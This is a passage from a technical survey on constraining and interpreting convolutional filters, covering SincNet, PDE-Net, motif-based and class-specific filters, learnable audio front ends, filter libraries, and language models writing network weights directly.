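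The pruning tests the explanation, because a badly wrong map would have led the researchers to remove filters that the network needed. But it is a test for engineers who build networks, and the main experiments didn't involve any users. Nobody asked a physician to spot a wrong diagnosis using a heat map, or an engineer to predict PFNet18's answer from its sixteen filters. Linse proposes a user study, but for a separate virtual-reality program that displays networks in three dimensions.

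## The case for constraining filters while still learning them

An engineer often knows what kind of filter a task needs but not the exact numbers. Someone building a system to recognise voices may be sure that its first filters should each pass one band of frequencies, but not know which bands best distinguish speakers. Fixed filters would require the engineer to guess those bands. Constraining the filters instead lets the engineer specify their general form and learn the exact values through training.

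Researchers constrain filters by calculating the weights from a formula, imposing equations that the weights must satisfy, or adding a penalty to the loss. A formula or an equation holds exactly throughout training. A penalty is weaker because the weights can deviate from the constraint if this reduces the model's error enough to offset the penalty.

### Two numbers per filter

In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) noted that when ordinary networks were trained on raw audio, many of the first-layer filters looked noisy or passed several unconnected frequency bands, especially when there was little training data. To avoid this, their network, SincNet, allows only band-pass filters in that layer.

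A band-pass filter is one low-pass filter minus another. The weights of an ideal low-pass filter with cutoff f are 2f·sinc(2πfn), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x, so the band from f₁ to f₂ needs

g[n] = 2f₂·sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁·sinc(2πf₁n)

Here n counts samples from the filter's centre, and f₁ and f₂ are fractions of the sampling rate. Training adjusts only these two cutoffs.

At 16,000 samples per second, the band from 2 to 6 kHz has f₁ = 1/8 and f₂ = 3/8. The middle five weights are (−0.318, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.318), much like the cosine wavelet (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/4 from the scattering example. To change the band to 1 to 3 kHz, an engineer halves both cutoffs and calculates the new weights, so the filter passes the recalculation test by design.

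The ideal filter has infinitely many weights. If we keep only those five, the filter lets through 14% of a constant signal, which it should block, and amplifies a 4 kHz wave by 14%. SincNet keeps 251 weights and fades them towards the ends with a standard window, which reduces these errors but blurs the edges of the band. At this sampling rate, 251 samples last only 16 milliseconds, and a filter that short can't isolate a band much narrower than 100 Hz. Even if the learned cutoffs are 20 Hz apart, the filter passes a much wider band.

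SincNet has 80 of these filters. An ordinary layer of the same size would have 80 × 251 = 20,080 weights to learn, while SincNet's layer has 160 parameters to learn. Doubling the length of the filters to make them more selective would not add any.

The 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show where the constraint helped. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each system misidentified the speaker.

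| System | TIMIT (462 speakers) | LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| SincNet | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Same network with ordinary filters | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Network on standard mel features | 0.86 | 1.55 |

The mel features come from fixed filters spaced on the *mel scale*, on which equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch. On TIMIT, the smaller dataset, SincNet made half as many errors as the network with ordinary filters but hardly fewer than the one with fixed mel filters. On LibriSpeech, its advantage was larger over the mel filters than over the ordinary ones. We would expect this pattern if a constraint makes up for missing data, although two datasets are limited evidence.

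Ravanelli and Bengio also added up the frequency responses of all the trained filters. The total had one peak near the typical pitch of the voice, a second near 500 Hz, and a third between 900 and 1,400 Hz. Important resonances of the vocal tract lie at the second and third peaks. The ordinary filters showed no such clear pattern. The main attraction of the method is that an engineer can check a result like this against what phoneticians know about speech.

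Engineers still use sinc filters. The segmentation network in pyannote.audio, a toolkit that works out who spoke when in a recording, begins with a SincNet layer. Researchers can compare the learned bands with known rhythms in brain recordings (EEG), such as the alpha rhythm at about 8 to 13 Hz, or, in machine-fault diagnosis, with the frequencies at which a damaged bearing should vibrate.

Other networks learn the centre and width of Gabor filters, and some fix the filters' shapes and learn only how strongly to use each one. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (Tarafdar, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, takes the second approach with banks of wavelets and of shearlets, which are wavelets stretched in one direction. The thesis also represents learned kernels as combinations of wavelets.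 One such model uses only 384 parameters to estimate the humidity of the atmosphere at different heights from microwave measurements. A companion model with 528 parameters estimates temperature, and Tarafdar reports that it explained about 99% of the variance on 28,052 unseen profiles.

### Equations that the weights must satisfy

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as temperature changes over time in terms of its spatial derivatives. PDE-Net, which Zichao Long, Yiping Lu and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns such an equation from data. At each time step, it filters the current state to estimate the derivatives, multiplies the estimates by learned coefficients, and adds them up to predict the next state. If the filters were unconstrained, we couldn't tell which derivative each coefficient multiplied.

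PDE-Net prevents this by fixing some of each filter's *moments*. For a one-dimensional filter with weight q[k] at distance k from the centre, the moments are

Mᵢ = (1/i!) · Σₖ kⁱ · q[k]

Take the filter (−1/2, 0, 1/2), whose weights sit at k = −1, 0 and 1.

- M₀ = −1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 0
- M₁ = (−1)(−1/2) + (1)(1/2) = 1
- M₂ = ½ · [(1)(−1/2) + (1)(1/2)] = 0

The moments are useful because of Taylor's theorem. If we slide the filter, without a flip, over samples of a smooth function u taken one unit apart, the output is

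M₀·u + M₁·u′ + M₂·u″ + M₃·u‴ + …

With moments 0, 1 and 0, the output is the first derivative plus an error that begins with a third-derivative term. For u = x² at x = 3, the filter gives (16 − 4)/2 = 6, the exact derivative. For u = x³ it gives (64 − 8)/2 = 28, while the true derivative is 27. The error of 1 is M₃ times the third derivative, or 1/6 × 6.

Three moments determine three weights completely, so this filter has nothing left to learn. A filter with five weights and the same first three moments has two free numbers, s and t:

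(0, −1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) + s·(−1, 2, 0, −2, 1) + t·(1, −4, 6, −4, 1)

The two added patterns give zero for any constant, straight line or parabola. Training can therefore change s and t freely, and the filter will still measure the first derivative of a smooth enough input. With s = −1/12 and t = 0, for example, the filter is also exact for x³. In two dimensions, a 5×5 filter has 25 weights, so fixing the six moments up to second order leaves 19 numbers to learn.

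The moments fix the filter's response to low frequencies but not to high ones, so an engineer who wants to know how the filter handles noise still has to look at the trained weights. Long and colleagues found that filters trained within these limits predicted better than filters frozen at standard values, so the remaining freedom was useful.

Belhassen Bayar and Matthew Stamm used a simpler constraint to detect edited photographs. In the first layer of their network, the centre weight of each filter must be −1 and the other weights must add up to 1. The other weights predict the centre pixel from its neighbours, and the filter's output is the prediction minus the actual value. This suppresses most of what the photograph shows and keeps the relations between neighbouring pixels, which editing tends to disturb.

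For example, suppose software enlarges an image by inserting the average between each pair of neighboring pixels, so that 10, 14, 12 becomes 10, 12, 14, 13, 12. The filter (1/2, −1, 1/2) outputs 0, −1.5, 0 on the new row. Every second output is zero because the inserted pixels are perfectly predictable from their neighbors, and an untouched photograph would hardly ever produce this pattern.

Ordinary training steps would break the constraint, so Bayar and Stamm restore it after each step by setting the centre weight back to −1 and rescaling the others to add up to 1. A person can therefore tell before training that the filter will measure prediction error. But the constraint doesn't determine which neighbours the filter uses or what kind of editing it is sensitive to.

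*Motifs*, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind, are an unusually good source of specified filters for geneticists. A network receives DNA as four channels, one per letter, with a 1 in the channel of the letter present and 0 in the others. Geneticists describe a motif with a table of how often each letter occurs at each position. The logarithm of each frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance can be used directly as a filter weight.

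Suppose a protein prefers TATA, and at each position the preferred letter occurs 85% of the time and each of the other three occurs 5% of the time. If all letters are equally common in the genome, the weight is log₂(0.85/0.25) = 1.77 for the preferred letter and log₂(0.05/0.25) = −2.32 for any other. TATA scores 7.1, and a sequence with one wrong letter scores 3.0. A bias of −5 followed by ReLU would keep only exact matches.

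Researchers differ in how freely they let training change the filters. In a large version of their network DanQ, Daniel Quang and Xiaohui Xie (2016) started about half of the filters at known motifs, then let training change them. Matthew Ploenzke and Rafael Irizarry (2018) instead constrained the weights so that each trained filter could still be read as a motif table, even if the motif was previously unknown. Education researchers have similarly built filters from experts' descriptions of student behaviour.

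### A penalty that ties filters to object parts

Formulas work best in the first layer, where the input has a physical meaning. Nobody has a formula for a filter that detects a cat's head from 512 learned channels. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) therefore leaves the weights of the late filters free and constrains their output, to encourage each filter to respond to one part of one kind of object without part labels.

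The method compares a filter's output, an n×n map, with a set of templates. There is one template for each position where the part might be. For a 4×4 map with the part in the second row and second column, the template is

```
-1   0  -1  -1
 0   1   0  -1
-1   0  -1  -1
-1  -1  -1  -1
```

times a small constant. To score a map, multiply it by the template position by position and add up the products. A map with a single response of 5 at the right place scores 5. If the filter also gives a response of 4 in the bottom right corner, the score drops to 1. One further template is negative everywhere and stands for images that don't contain the part.

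The added loss is minus the mutual information between the maps and the templates. The mutual information is large when a map leaves little doubt about which template fits. Zhang, Wu and Zhu show that minimising the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and about where the part is in the map. During training, each filter's category is the one whose images activate it most.

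They applied the loss to the top convolutional layer of four older image networks and to an extra layer they added above it. To measure interpretability, they used images in which people had outlined the heads, legs and other parts of animals. A filter matched a part if the area they shared was more than 0.2 of the area they covered together, a much stricter threshold than the 0.04 used by Bau and colleagues. The table shows, as percentages, how often on average a filter matched the part it matched best, and how accurately the networks told one kind of animal from the others.

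| Network | Part match, ordinary | Part match, with the loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.8 | 65.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| VGG-M | 35.7 | 70.8 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| VGG-S | 25.7 | 39.0 | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| VGG-16 | 49.5 | 77.0 | 98.7 | 95.4 |

The match rate roughly doubled in two networks and rose by about half in the others. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and in VGG-16 the drop meant more than three times as many errors as before.

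The constrained networks were more accurate at sorting images into six kinds of animal. VGG-16 improved from 89.7% to 91.6% and VGG-S from 78.2% to 86.1%. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that filters with clear meanings early in training make the rest of the learning easier. The extra layer may also have helped, since the ordinary networks they describe didn't have one.

Some of the gain in part matching comes from a mask rather than from what the filters learned. On every image, the network finds the strongest response in each map and erases everything at least a quarter of the map's width away from it. The part-match score uses these masked maps, so a filter that responds to both heads and legs would be scored only on the stronger response.

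A separate measure avoids most of this problem because it uses only the position of the strongest response. If a filter follows one part, the distance from that position to a landmark such as the head should be similar in every picture. For AlexNet on photographs of birds, the typical variation in this distance fell from 15% of the image's diagonal to 7%. So the filters became more consistent, though probably by less than the match rates imply.

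The longer journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), describes the limits of the method, which assumes one target object per image. The researchers didn't test it on residual networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. The parts may also have no name, because a filter can respond to half a part or to the place where two parts meet. Most filters responded to the animals' heads.

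These filters often pass the naming test, and a person can predict roughly where they will respond. But they fail the recalculation test, because an engineer who needs a filter for hooves instead of heads has to retrain the network and hope that one of the filters learns to detect hooves.

### Filters that belong to one class

Later methods dropped parts and tied filters to whole classes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, add a table of gates after the last convolutional layer, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pairing of a filter and a class. In some rounds of training, the network sees the image's correct label and multiplies each channel by its gate for that class. In the other rounds it runs without gates, as it does after training. The full loss is

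L = E + λ₁·E_gated + λ₂·P

where E is the ordinary classification loss, E_gated is the same loss with the gates in place, P penalises a table with too many open gates, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Each filter must have at least one fully open gate, so training can't reduce the penalty by closing everything. Similar classes may share filters.

The method's effect was clearest when the researchers removed filters. A small ResNet trained with the method on CIFAR-10 could no longer recognise planes after losing its filters for "plane". An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the tenth of its filters that responded most to planes. The method barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 (91.9%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training), but lowered it from 69.8% to 67.8% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

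*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gates with probabilities. For each image, the network randomly samples filters according to their probabilities of belonging to the image's class, and must classify the image both from those filters alone and from all of them. The researchers first took the class from the correct label, but the choice of filters then revealed the label, and the loss for the reduced set soon fell to zero. They now take the class from the network's prediction.

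On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of images correctly using only the class's own filters, and 33.3% without them. The first figure is weaker evidence than the second that the filters matter to their class, because the choice of filters still reveals what the network predicted. The table shows how much the constraint reduced ordinary accuracy, again in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary ResNet-18 | With class-specific filters |
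|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5 | 72.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9 | 55.5 |

The loss grows with the number of classes, which makes sense if classes need to share features. A network that distinguishes ten kinds of object can have separate filters for each, but with 200 classes it would have to learn filters for fur many times over. In the same study, the gate method reached only 83.0% on CIFAR-10, far below the result that Liang and colleagues reported with a smaller network, so its accuracy may depend a lot on how it is set up.

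Class-specific filters are easy to name, but the names are not very informative. A filter labelled "cat" might respond to ears, fur or the sofas that cats often sit on. Part filters reveal more about what is in the image, though the network has to learn on its own which parts are useful to detect.

### Audio filters that hardly move

The case for constrained learning depends on training finding good values for the few parameters it can adjust. Studies of audio networks have cast doubt on whether it does. Most of these studies used LEAF, a successor to SincNet.

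*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) introduces a system designed to replace mel features. It has 40 Gabor filters, each 401 samples long, and learns only the centre frequency and width of each, so it learns 80 numbers instead of the 16,040 needed to learn every sample separately. The network then squares the outputs, smooths them over time with filters whose widths it also learns, and compresses loud and quiet sounds into a similar range. This compression, called PCEN, has four learned numbers for each channel.

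Zeghidour and colleagues first tried letting training change all 401 weights of each filter. The filters became spiky and spread widely across the spectrum, and the network was prone to overfitting. The Gabor formula solved those problems, and they reported that LEAF outperformed mel features across eight tasks. They also noticed that filters which started in order of frequency generally stayed in order, even when nothing forced them to. In hindsight, this was a hint that training wasn't moving the filters far from where they started.

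Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) built a much faster version, EfficientLEAF, and compared it with fixed mel filters on six tasks. Both systems in the table use the same type of compression, and the figures are average percent accuracies over three runs.

| Task | Learned front end | Fixed mel filters |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Language spoken | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Emotion in speech | 60.2 | 58.8 |
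| Musical instrument | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Musical pitch | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Bird species | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The original LEAF did better on languages (91.5%) but worse on emotion (50.2%). Schlüter and Gutenbrunner found that the learned centres and widths stayed close to their starting values. When they raised the front end's learning rate, some of its parameters settled at new values, but accuracy fell.

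Filters that start on the mel scale may stay there because the mel scale is best. Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, lean towards this explanation. They trained LEAF to spot keywords, recognise emotions and identify languages. The Gabor filters and smoothing filters did not change appreciably on any task; only the compression did. A front end completely frozen at its starting values scored 94.8% on keywords, compared with 95.2% for a fully trained one, and did slightly better on the other two tasks.

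Starting the filters from different positions would test this explanation. *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) had already reported such a test with four starting points: the mel and Bark scales, which are based on human hearing, even spacing, and a deliberately poor random placement. The network learned either to detect speech in noisy recordings or to identify 397 species of bird. Birdsong is much higher in pitch than speech, so one would expect the two tasks to move the filters toward different frequencies.

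They used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far each filter moved. It is 0 if the filter's frequency response didn't change and 1 if the old and new responses don't overlap. For a bell-shaped filter that moves a little without changing its width, the distance equals the shift divided by the filter's width at half its height, so a distance of 0.07 means a shift of 7% of that width. The F1 score in the table combines missed speech and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The arrows run from results with filters frozen at their initial values to results with learned filters.

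| Starting filters | Distance moved, speech | Distance moved, birds | F1 score, speech | Accuracy, birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 71.6 → 73.4 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 71.4 → 71.8 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 70.8 → 71.6 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 68.1 → 71.5 |

Training did not move the other filters towards the mel scale, as it should have if that scale were best. Evenly spaced filters barely moved on speech and still gave the best results on both tasks. The random filters on speech started out worst and had the most room to improve, but they improved least. Anderson and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck near where it starts.

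"Do not learn" is too strong for the bird filters, though. Their average distance of 0.51 means a shift of more than half a filter's width, and the random filters gained 3.4 points and nearly caught up with the mel filters. Learning improved the scores in every row of the table, and Anderson and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. But even the bird filters changed only locally, and only the random filter bank changed its overall layout, becoming more evenly spaced.

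The formula itself may be part of the reason. In SincNet, the effect of the upper cutoff on each weight is

∂g[n]/∂f₂ = 2·cos(2πf₂n)

Shifting the cutoff slightly therefore adds or removes a wave at exactly that frequency, and the gradient depends only on whether slightly more or less of that wave would help the network. If a filter's band ends at 700 Hz, the gradient doesn't reflect that the most useful sounds are at 3 kHz. Gabor filters have the same limitation, because their gradients depend only on frequencies that the bell already covers. Later layers can also compensate for a badly placed filter by reweighting its neighbours, which further reduces the benefit of moving it. This fits the pattern of local adjustments but doesn't prove that the gradients cause it.

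An earlier comparison on speech also suggests that the choice of initial filters matters more than training them. According to *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio* (2023), a network with freely learned filters got 29.2% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT. Fixing the filters to the mel scale cut the error rate by 10.9 points to 18.3%, and training them further cut it by another 0.5 points to 17.8%, the same as with ordinary mel features. Designers of newer filter banks seem to accept this. For example, *ISAC* (2025) offers filters based on human hearing that are short enough to train efficiently, and notes that learnable front ends benefit from starting with such filters.

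The benefit of learning the filters may depend on the training task. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* reports that LEAF beat fixed mel features by 14 percentage points when the network learned from unlabelled sounds.

In the same 2022 paper, randomly placed filters also worked remarkably well. The 14 points are for the whole front end, including the trainable compression, so they don't show that moving the filters caused the difference.

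Anyone building a classifier should choose the starting filters carefully and not expect training to correct a poor choice. It may even be enough to freeze the filters and train only the compression. Meng and colleagues adapted an emotion recogniser to noise by retraining just the compression step on 546 noisy recordings, after which the system performed better with both hiss and background chatter.

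The problem is more serious for someone who wants to interpret the filters. If a trained filter passes 480 to 560 Hz but started at 490 to 570 Hz, the band mostly reflects the engineer's choice, not what the network learned. Ravanelli and Bengio found peaks in SincNet's trained filters, but they compared those filters with an ordinary network's and not with SincNet's own mel-spaced start, so the peaks are open to the same doubt. Some of the cutoffs presumably did move, since a mel-spaced bank shouldn't have peaks of that kind, but it would take several runs from different starting points to show that speech data reliably moves them to those frequencies.

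Another response is to stop looking for a single best set of filters. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025), Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues fix the centre frequencies of their Gabor filters but let the widths change as the system runs, as the inner ear does. For each short stretch of sound, a small neural network and a hand-written rule together determine each filter's *Q-factor*, its centre frequency divided by its width. A filter centred at 3,000 Hz is 2,000 Hz wide if Q is 1.5 and 1,200 Hz wide if Q is 2.5. The rule makes filters wider and less sensitive when the input is loud.

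They report that this front end outperformed LEAF and other learnable front ends on speech, music and everyday sounds. An engineer can still write down every filter's frequency response at any given moment, but predicting the response a moment later requires understanding the small network that sets Q, whose weights are unconstrained. A simplified version drops the hand-written rule and leaves the widths entirely to that network.

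## Tools that turn an engineer's specification into filters

Narwaria proposes building networks in two steps. An engineer first develops a base model from what people already know about the problem, and training then refines it on data from the application. Narwaria expects such networks to be more accurate and easier to scrutinise, but doesn't test the idea. To try it, an engineer needs software that turns a specification into filters and a way to check that the filters still meet the specification after training.

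### Five directions for design

Narwaria lists five ways to combine engineering knowledge with learning, with published examples of each.

- Prepare the input. A fully connected network that learns to map a pixel's coordinates to its colour tends to produce blurry images. If the engineer replaces each coordinate with sines and cosines of several frequencies, the same network can learn fine detail.
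- Build a known system into the network. In *deep unfolding*, each repetition of an iterative algorithm becomes a layer. A network that sharpens photographs can alternate between an exact formula, which fits the image to a known blur, and a learned denoiser.
- Use signal theory to improve one component, for example by pooling with a Fourier transform.
- Start from known tools instead of training from scratch. Narwaria's example is DDSP (differentiable digital signal processing), a framework for audio.
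- Display what the layers learn. One group applied principal component analysis to the outputs of filters to detect images that someone had altered to fool a network.

DDSP shows how software can turn a specification into filter weights. For each short stretch of sound, a neural network outputs a gain for each frequency, and standard signal-processing code calculates a filter with roughly that response. An engineer can read the gains directly, but the network that produces them has ordinary learned weights.

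Narwaria doesn't explain how to keep the base model readable while training refines it. Suppose an engineer starts with the three-sample average for the 1.25 kHz cutoff, and training changes its weights from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.30, 0.45, 0.20). The response at the cutoff rises from 0.70 to 0.73, which slightly misses the requirement, while the leak at the highest frequency falls from 0.33 to 0.05. The engineer can calculate these changes because the result is still a single filter, but has to remember to check.

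### What existing software can do

Several open-source libraries let engineers specify filters inside a trainable network. The four described here differ in what the engineer can specify and what training can then change.

| Library | What the engineer states | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Kymatio | Number of scales and directions of the wavelets | Nothing in the filters |
| Kornia | A standard filter, such as Sobel or a Gaussian blur, and its size | The width of a blur, if the engineer allows it |
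| SpeechBrain's sinc layer | Number and length of the filters, lowest cutoff, narrowest band | Both cutoffs of each filter |
| escnn | A symmetry, such as rotation by 45° | How much of each permitted pattern a filter contains |

Kymatio computes the scattering transform. With three scales and eight directions, it produces the 217 channels described earlier, which an engineer can feed into any trainable classifier. Kornia is a broader toolbox whose filters let gradients pass through, so an engineer can put a fixed blur in the middle of a network to prevent aliasing and still train the layers before it.

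SpeechBrain's layer uses SincNet's formula and starts with bands spaced on the mel scale. The engineer can set a minimum bandwidth (50 Hz by default), but the layer has no setting to keep a particular filter between, say, 300 and 500 Hz. The 50 Hz default also allows narrower bands than a filter of SincNet's length can isolate.

With the escnn library, the engineer specifies how the output should change when the image rotates or flips, and the library works out which filters satisfy this. If the output should rotate with the image in quarter turns, all four corners of a 3×3 filter must have the same weight, and so must the four cells between them, which leaves three weights to learn instead of nine. Such a filter can detect spots but can't tell a vertical edge from a horizontal one. To distinguish them, the engineer specifies a set of channels that swap places as the image rotates, and the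 library uses one learned pattern in all four orientations.

escnn also has a built-in test that transforms an input and compares the outputs, so an engineer can confirm after training that the symmetry still holds. None of the four libraries seems to offer the same for frequency. An engineer can't state a passband, such as "at least 0.7 from 300 to 500 Hz and at most 0.01 for a constant signal", and have the library report which trained filters violate it. The ExplainFix tools plot the spectra of a network's filters, but they don't compare them with a requirement either.

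Most of the parts needed for such a tool already exist. SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, can calculate filter weights from a list of bands to pass and block, and it can compute the frequency response of any filter. An engineer could connect SciPy to a network with a short program. This would be useful for filters that act on a single channel, particularly in the first layer. For a filter that covers 64 channels, the program would report 64 separate responses and would not account for the ReLUs between layers.

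### Weights from a description in words

These libraries only accept requirements that their designers anticipated. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT described a much more general tool in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had a large language model read, edit and write the weights of other networks by reasoning about them, without a training loop. They call this *weight-space programming*.

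Most of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From the 17,253 weights of a small network, and without tools, it identified the game the network played as Breakout. It also wrote small game-playing networks that beat networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the most widely discussed experiment, it changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

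These tools are attractive because engineers could state a requirement in words and get back weights, with a reason for each. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models wrote a network that steers a real tractor. The paper argues that nobody can explain why a particular weight in a trained controller has its value, and that a controller trained for one steering delay doesn't work for another. Narwaria makes a similar criticism of filters.

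Within a day, Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could do everything in the MIT post. The game networks have labelled inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", for each cell of the game's grid. Three lines of Python can show which cells the first layer weights most heavily, and for several games the resulting map reveals the answer. The dimensions in Goedecke's code imply that 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in that layer, so the model had to interpret few weights with unlabelled inputs.

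Goedecke also pointed out that Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to get stuck in loops on long answers, rather than simply being bad at mathematics. The edit mostly fixed the looping. Takehi and colleagues describe the edit similarly, so they and Goedecke disagree about how impressive it is.

Matthew Honnibal published a post on the same day that called the MIT article misleading. In a later study of medical images, Lindholz and colleagues summarised both critics' objections, which were that the networks the model wrote from raw weights alone are small and that most results depend on tools and on running the network. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted the eight experiments by strength. Some rest on thousands of trials, and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Maier credited Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs, which let others check the results.

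If Goedecke is right that people could do the same, that suggests people can read a first layer's weights when its inputs have names, much as they can read filters that act directly on pixels.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks. The best models could read small networks and write working control policies without running them, but they couldn't compress language models without data or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Filter theory is still a better way to recognise impossible requests, such as the 1.25 kHz cutoff for a two-sample filter.

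### A medical classifier written without images

In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) answered the objection about tools by not allowing any. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write every weight of a small convolutional network in a single reply, without seeing an image or running code. The network is simple enough for a person to follow.

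1. Ten 3×3 filters slide over a 28×28 greyscale image, in which −1 is black and 1 is white.
2. ReLU removes the negative responses.
3. Each channel is averaged over blocks of 4×4 pixels, which leaves a 7×7 grid.
4. For each possible answer, the network multiplies every grid cell of every channel by a weight and adds up the results.

With g for the averaged channels, M for the weights in the last step and c for a bias, the output is

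output = c + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ Mₖ[i, j] · gₖ[i, j]

For a yes-or-no question, this takes 100 numbers for the filters and 491 for the output. Lindholz and colleagues used only one convolutional layer so that every weight would refer to a filter, a region or a class. With more layers, the model would have had to write rules about features of features.

The prompt described the dataset, the labels and the network, but not what the images look like. In one reply for breast ultrasound, Opus wrote a darkness filter with nine weights of −1/9 and a bias of −0.3, which responds where the average of nine pixels is below −0.3. Its output weight is −0.3 in each of the nine central cells, because malignant masses tend to be large, dark and central. Another filter, with positive output weights, responds where a dark area lies above a bright one, which is common under benign cysts. The final bias is +1.2, and a total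 below zero means "malignant".

These weights are simple enough for a reader to check a prediction by hand. For a black square, 12 pixels wide, in the centre of a mid-grey image, the darkness filter lowers the total by about 1.6, the edge below the square raises it by about 0.2, and the bias adds 1.2. The total is about −0.2, so the network classifies the square as malignant. If the square has a brightness of −0.8 instead of −1, the total is about +0.2 and the classification changes to benign.

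The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Figures for the written networks are averages over three replies. MedSigLIP is a medical image-and-text model with about 400 million parameters in its image encoder, used here without labelled examples. The last two columns are for the same small network after ordinary training.

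| Task | Opus | Astra | MedSigLIP | 256 labelled images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 14 findings | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.273 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.643 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
| CT organs, axial | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.656 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| CT organs, coronal | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
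| CT organs, sagittal | 0.759 | 0.721 | 0.618 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| Mean of these six | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.828 | 0.892 |

The written networks beat chance on all six tasks and beat MedSigLIP, a far larger model, on five. Lindholz and colleagues note that MedSigLIP was at a disadvantage because it was given enlarged low-resolution images and untuned prompts. Training on 256 labelled images gave better results on every task, although it beat Opus by only 0.001 on the 14 chest findings.

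The models were given no images, but they may have had prior information about the six datasets, which have been public since 2020. Without being told, Opus wrote that about 73% of the breast images are normal or benign, and the true figure is 73.1%. It used this figure only to set the bias, which doesn't affect the AUC of a yes-or-no task, but other prior information about the datasets may have helped.

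### Textbook filters and a wrong assumption

Lindholz and colleagues compared the weights Opus wrote with those learned by training the same network. In Opus's networks, between 22% and 94% of the weights were exactly zero, and the rest took few distinct values, such as 0.25 and 0.5. In the trained networks, no weight was zero, and nearly every weight was unique.

The seventh task was to decide from a side-view MRI slice whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards. Opus wrote four edge detectors in different orientations and left the other six filters empty. Astra filled all ten with standard filters: the identity filter (which copies the image), centre-surround filters, and diagonal line and edge detectors. Training produced smooth patterns that mixed several of these functions. An engineer could name most of the written filters at a glance, but few of the trained ones.

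But on this task, Opus's networks reached an AUC of 0.764, while Astra's reached 0.136, far below chance. Training on 117 labelled images gave an AUC of 0.996.

All six written networks treat a line like "/" as evidence of a backward bend and a line like "\\" as evidence of a forward one, which is correct for these images. Opus's networks detect such lines across the whole image. Astra's follow the medical definition more literally, which is based on the angle between the uterine cavity and the cervical canal. They compare the slope in the upper part of the image with the slope in the lower part, on the assumption that the canal is there. The images aren't laid out that way, so the lower part pushed Astra's networks towards the wrong answer, giving an AUC between 0.121 and 0.241 when used alone.

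An AUC of 0.136 means that the networks separated the two classes quite well but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of the output would have given 0.864, better than Opus. A few labelled images would have been enough to reveal the error, which was a mistake about where the anatomy appears in the images. Reading the weights would not have revealed it, because the filters match their descriptions and the output rule follows the textbook.

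Lindholz and colleagues argue that a radiologist can review every weight of a written network, and that such a network can't rely unnoticed on shortcuts such as the hospital's text markers on an X-ray. The review is realistic for 591 numbers with stated reasons. The second claim is too strong, because a filter for bright tissue also responds to a bright marker in the region that the output uses. The uterus networks also show that a reviewer needs to see images as well as weights.

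The method can also be used with more than one convolutional layer. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier with two convolutional layers. The rules prohibited fitting and searching, but after each attempt Claude received feedback on the classifier's accuracy and which digits it had confused. Toumbourou found that Claude relied on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning, much like the engineers who designed filters for early digit recognisers.

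### Recalculating filters that training produced

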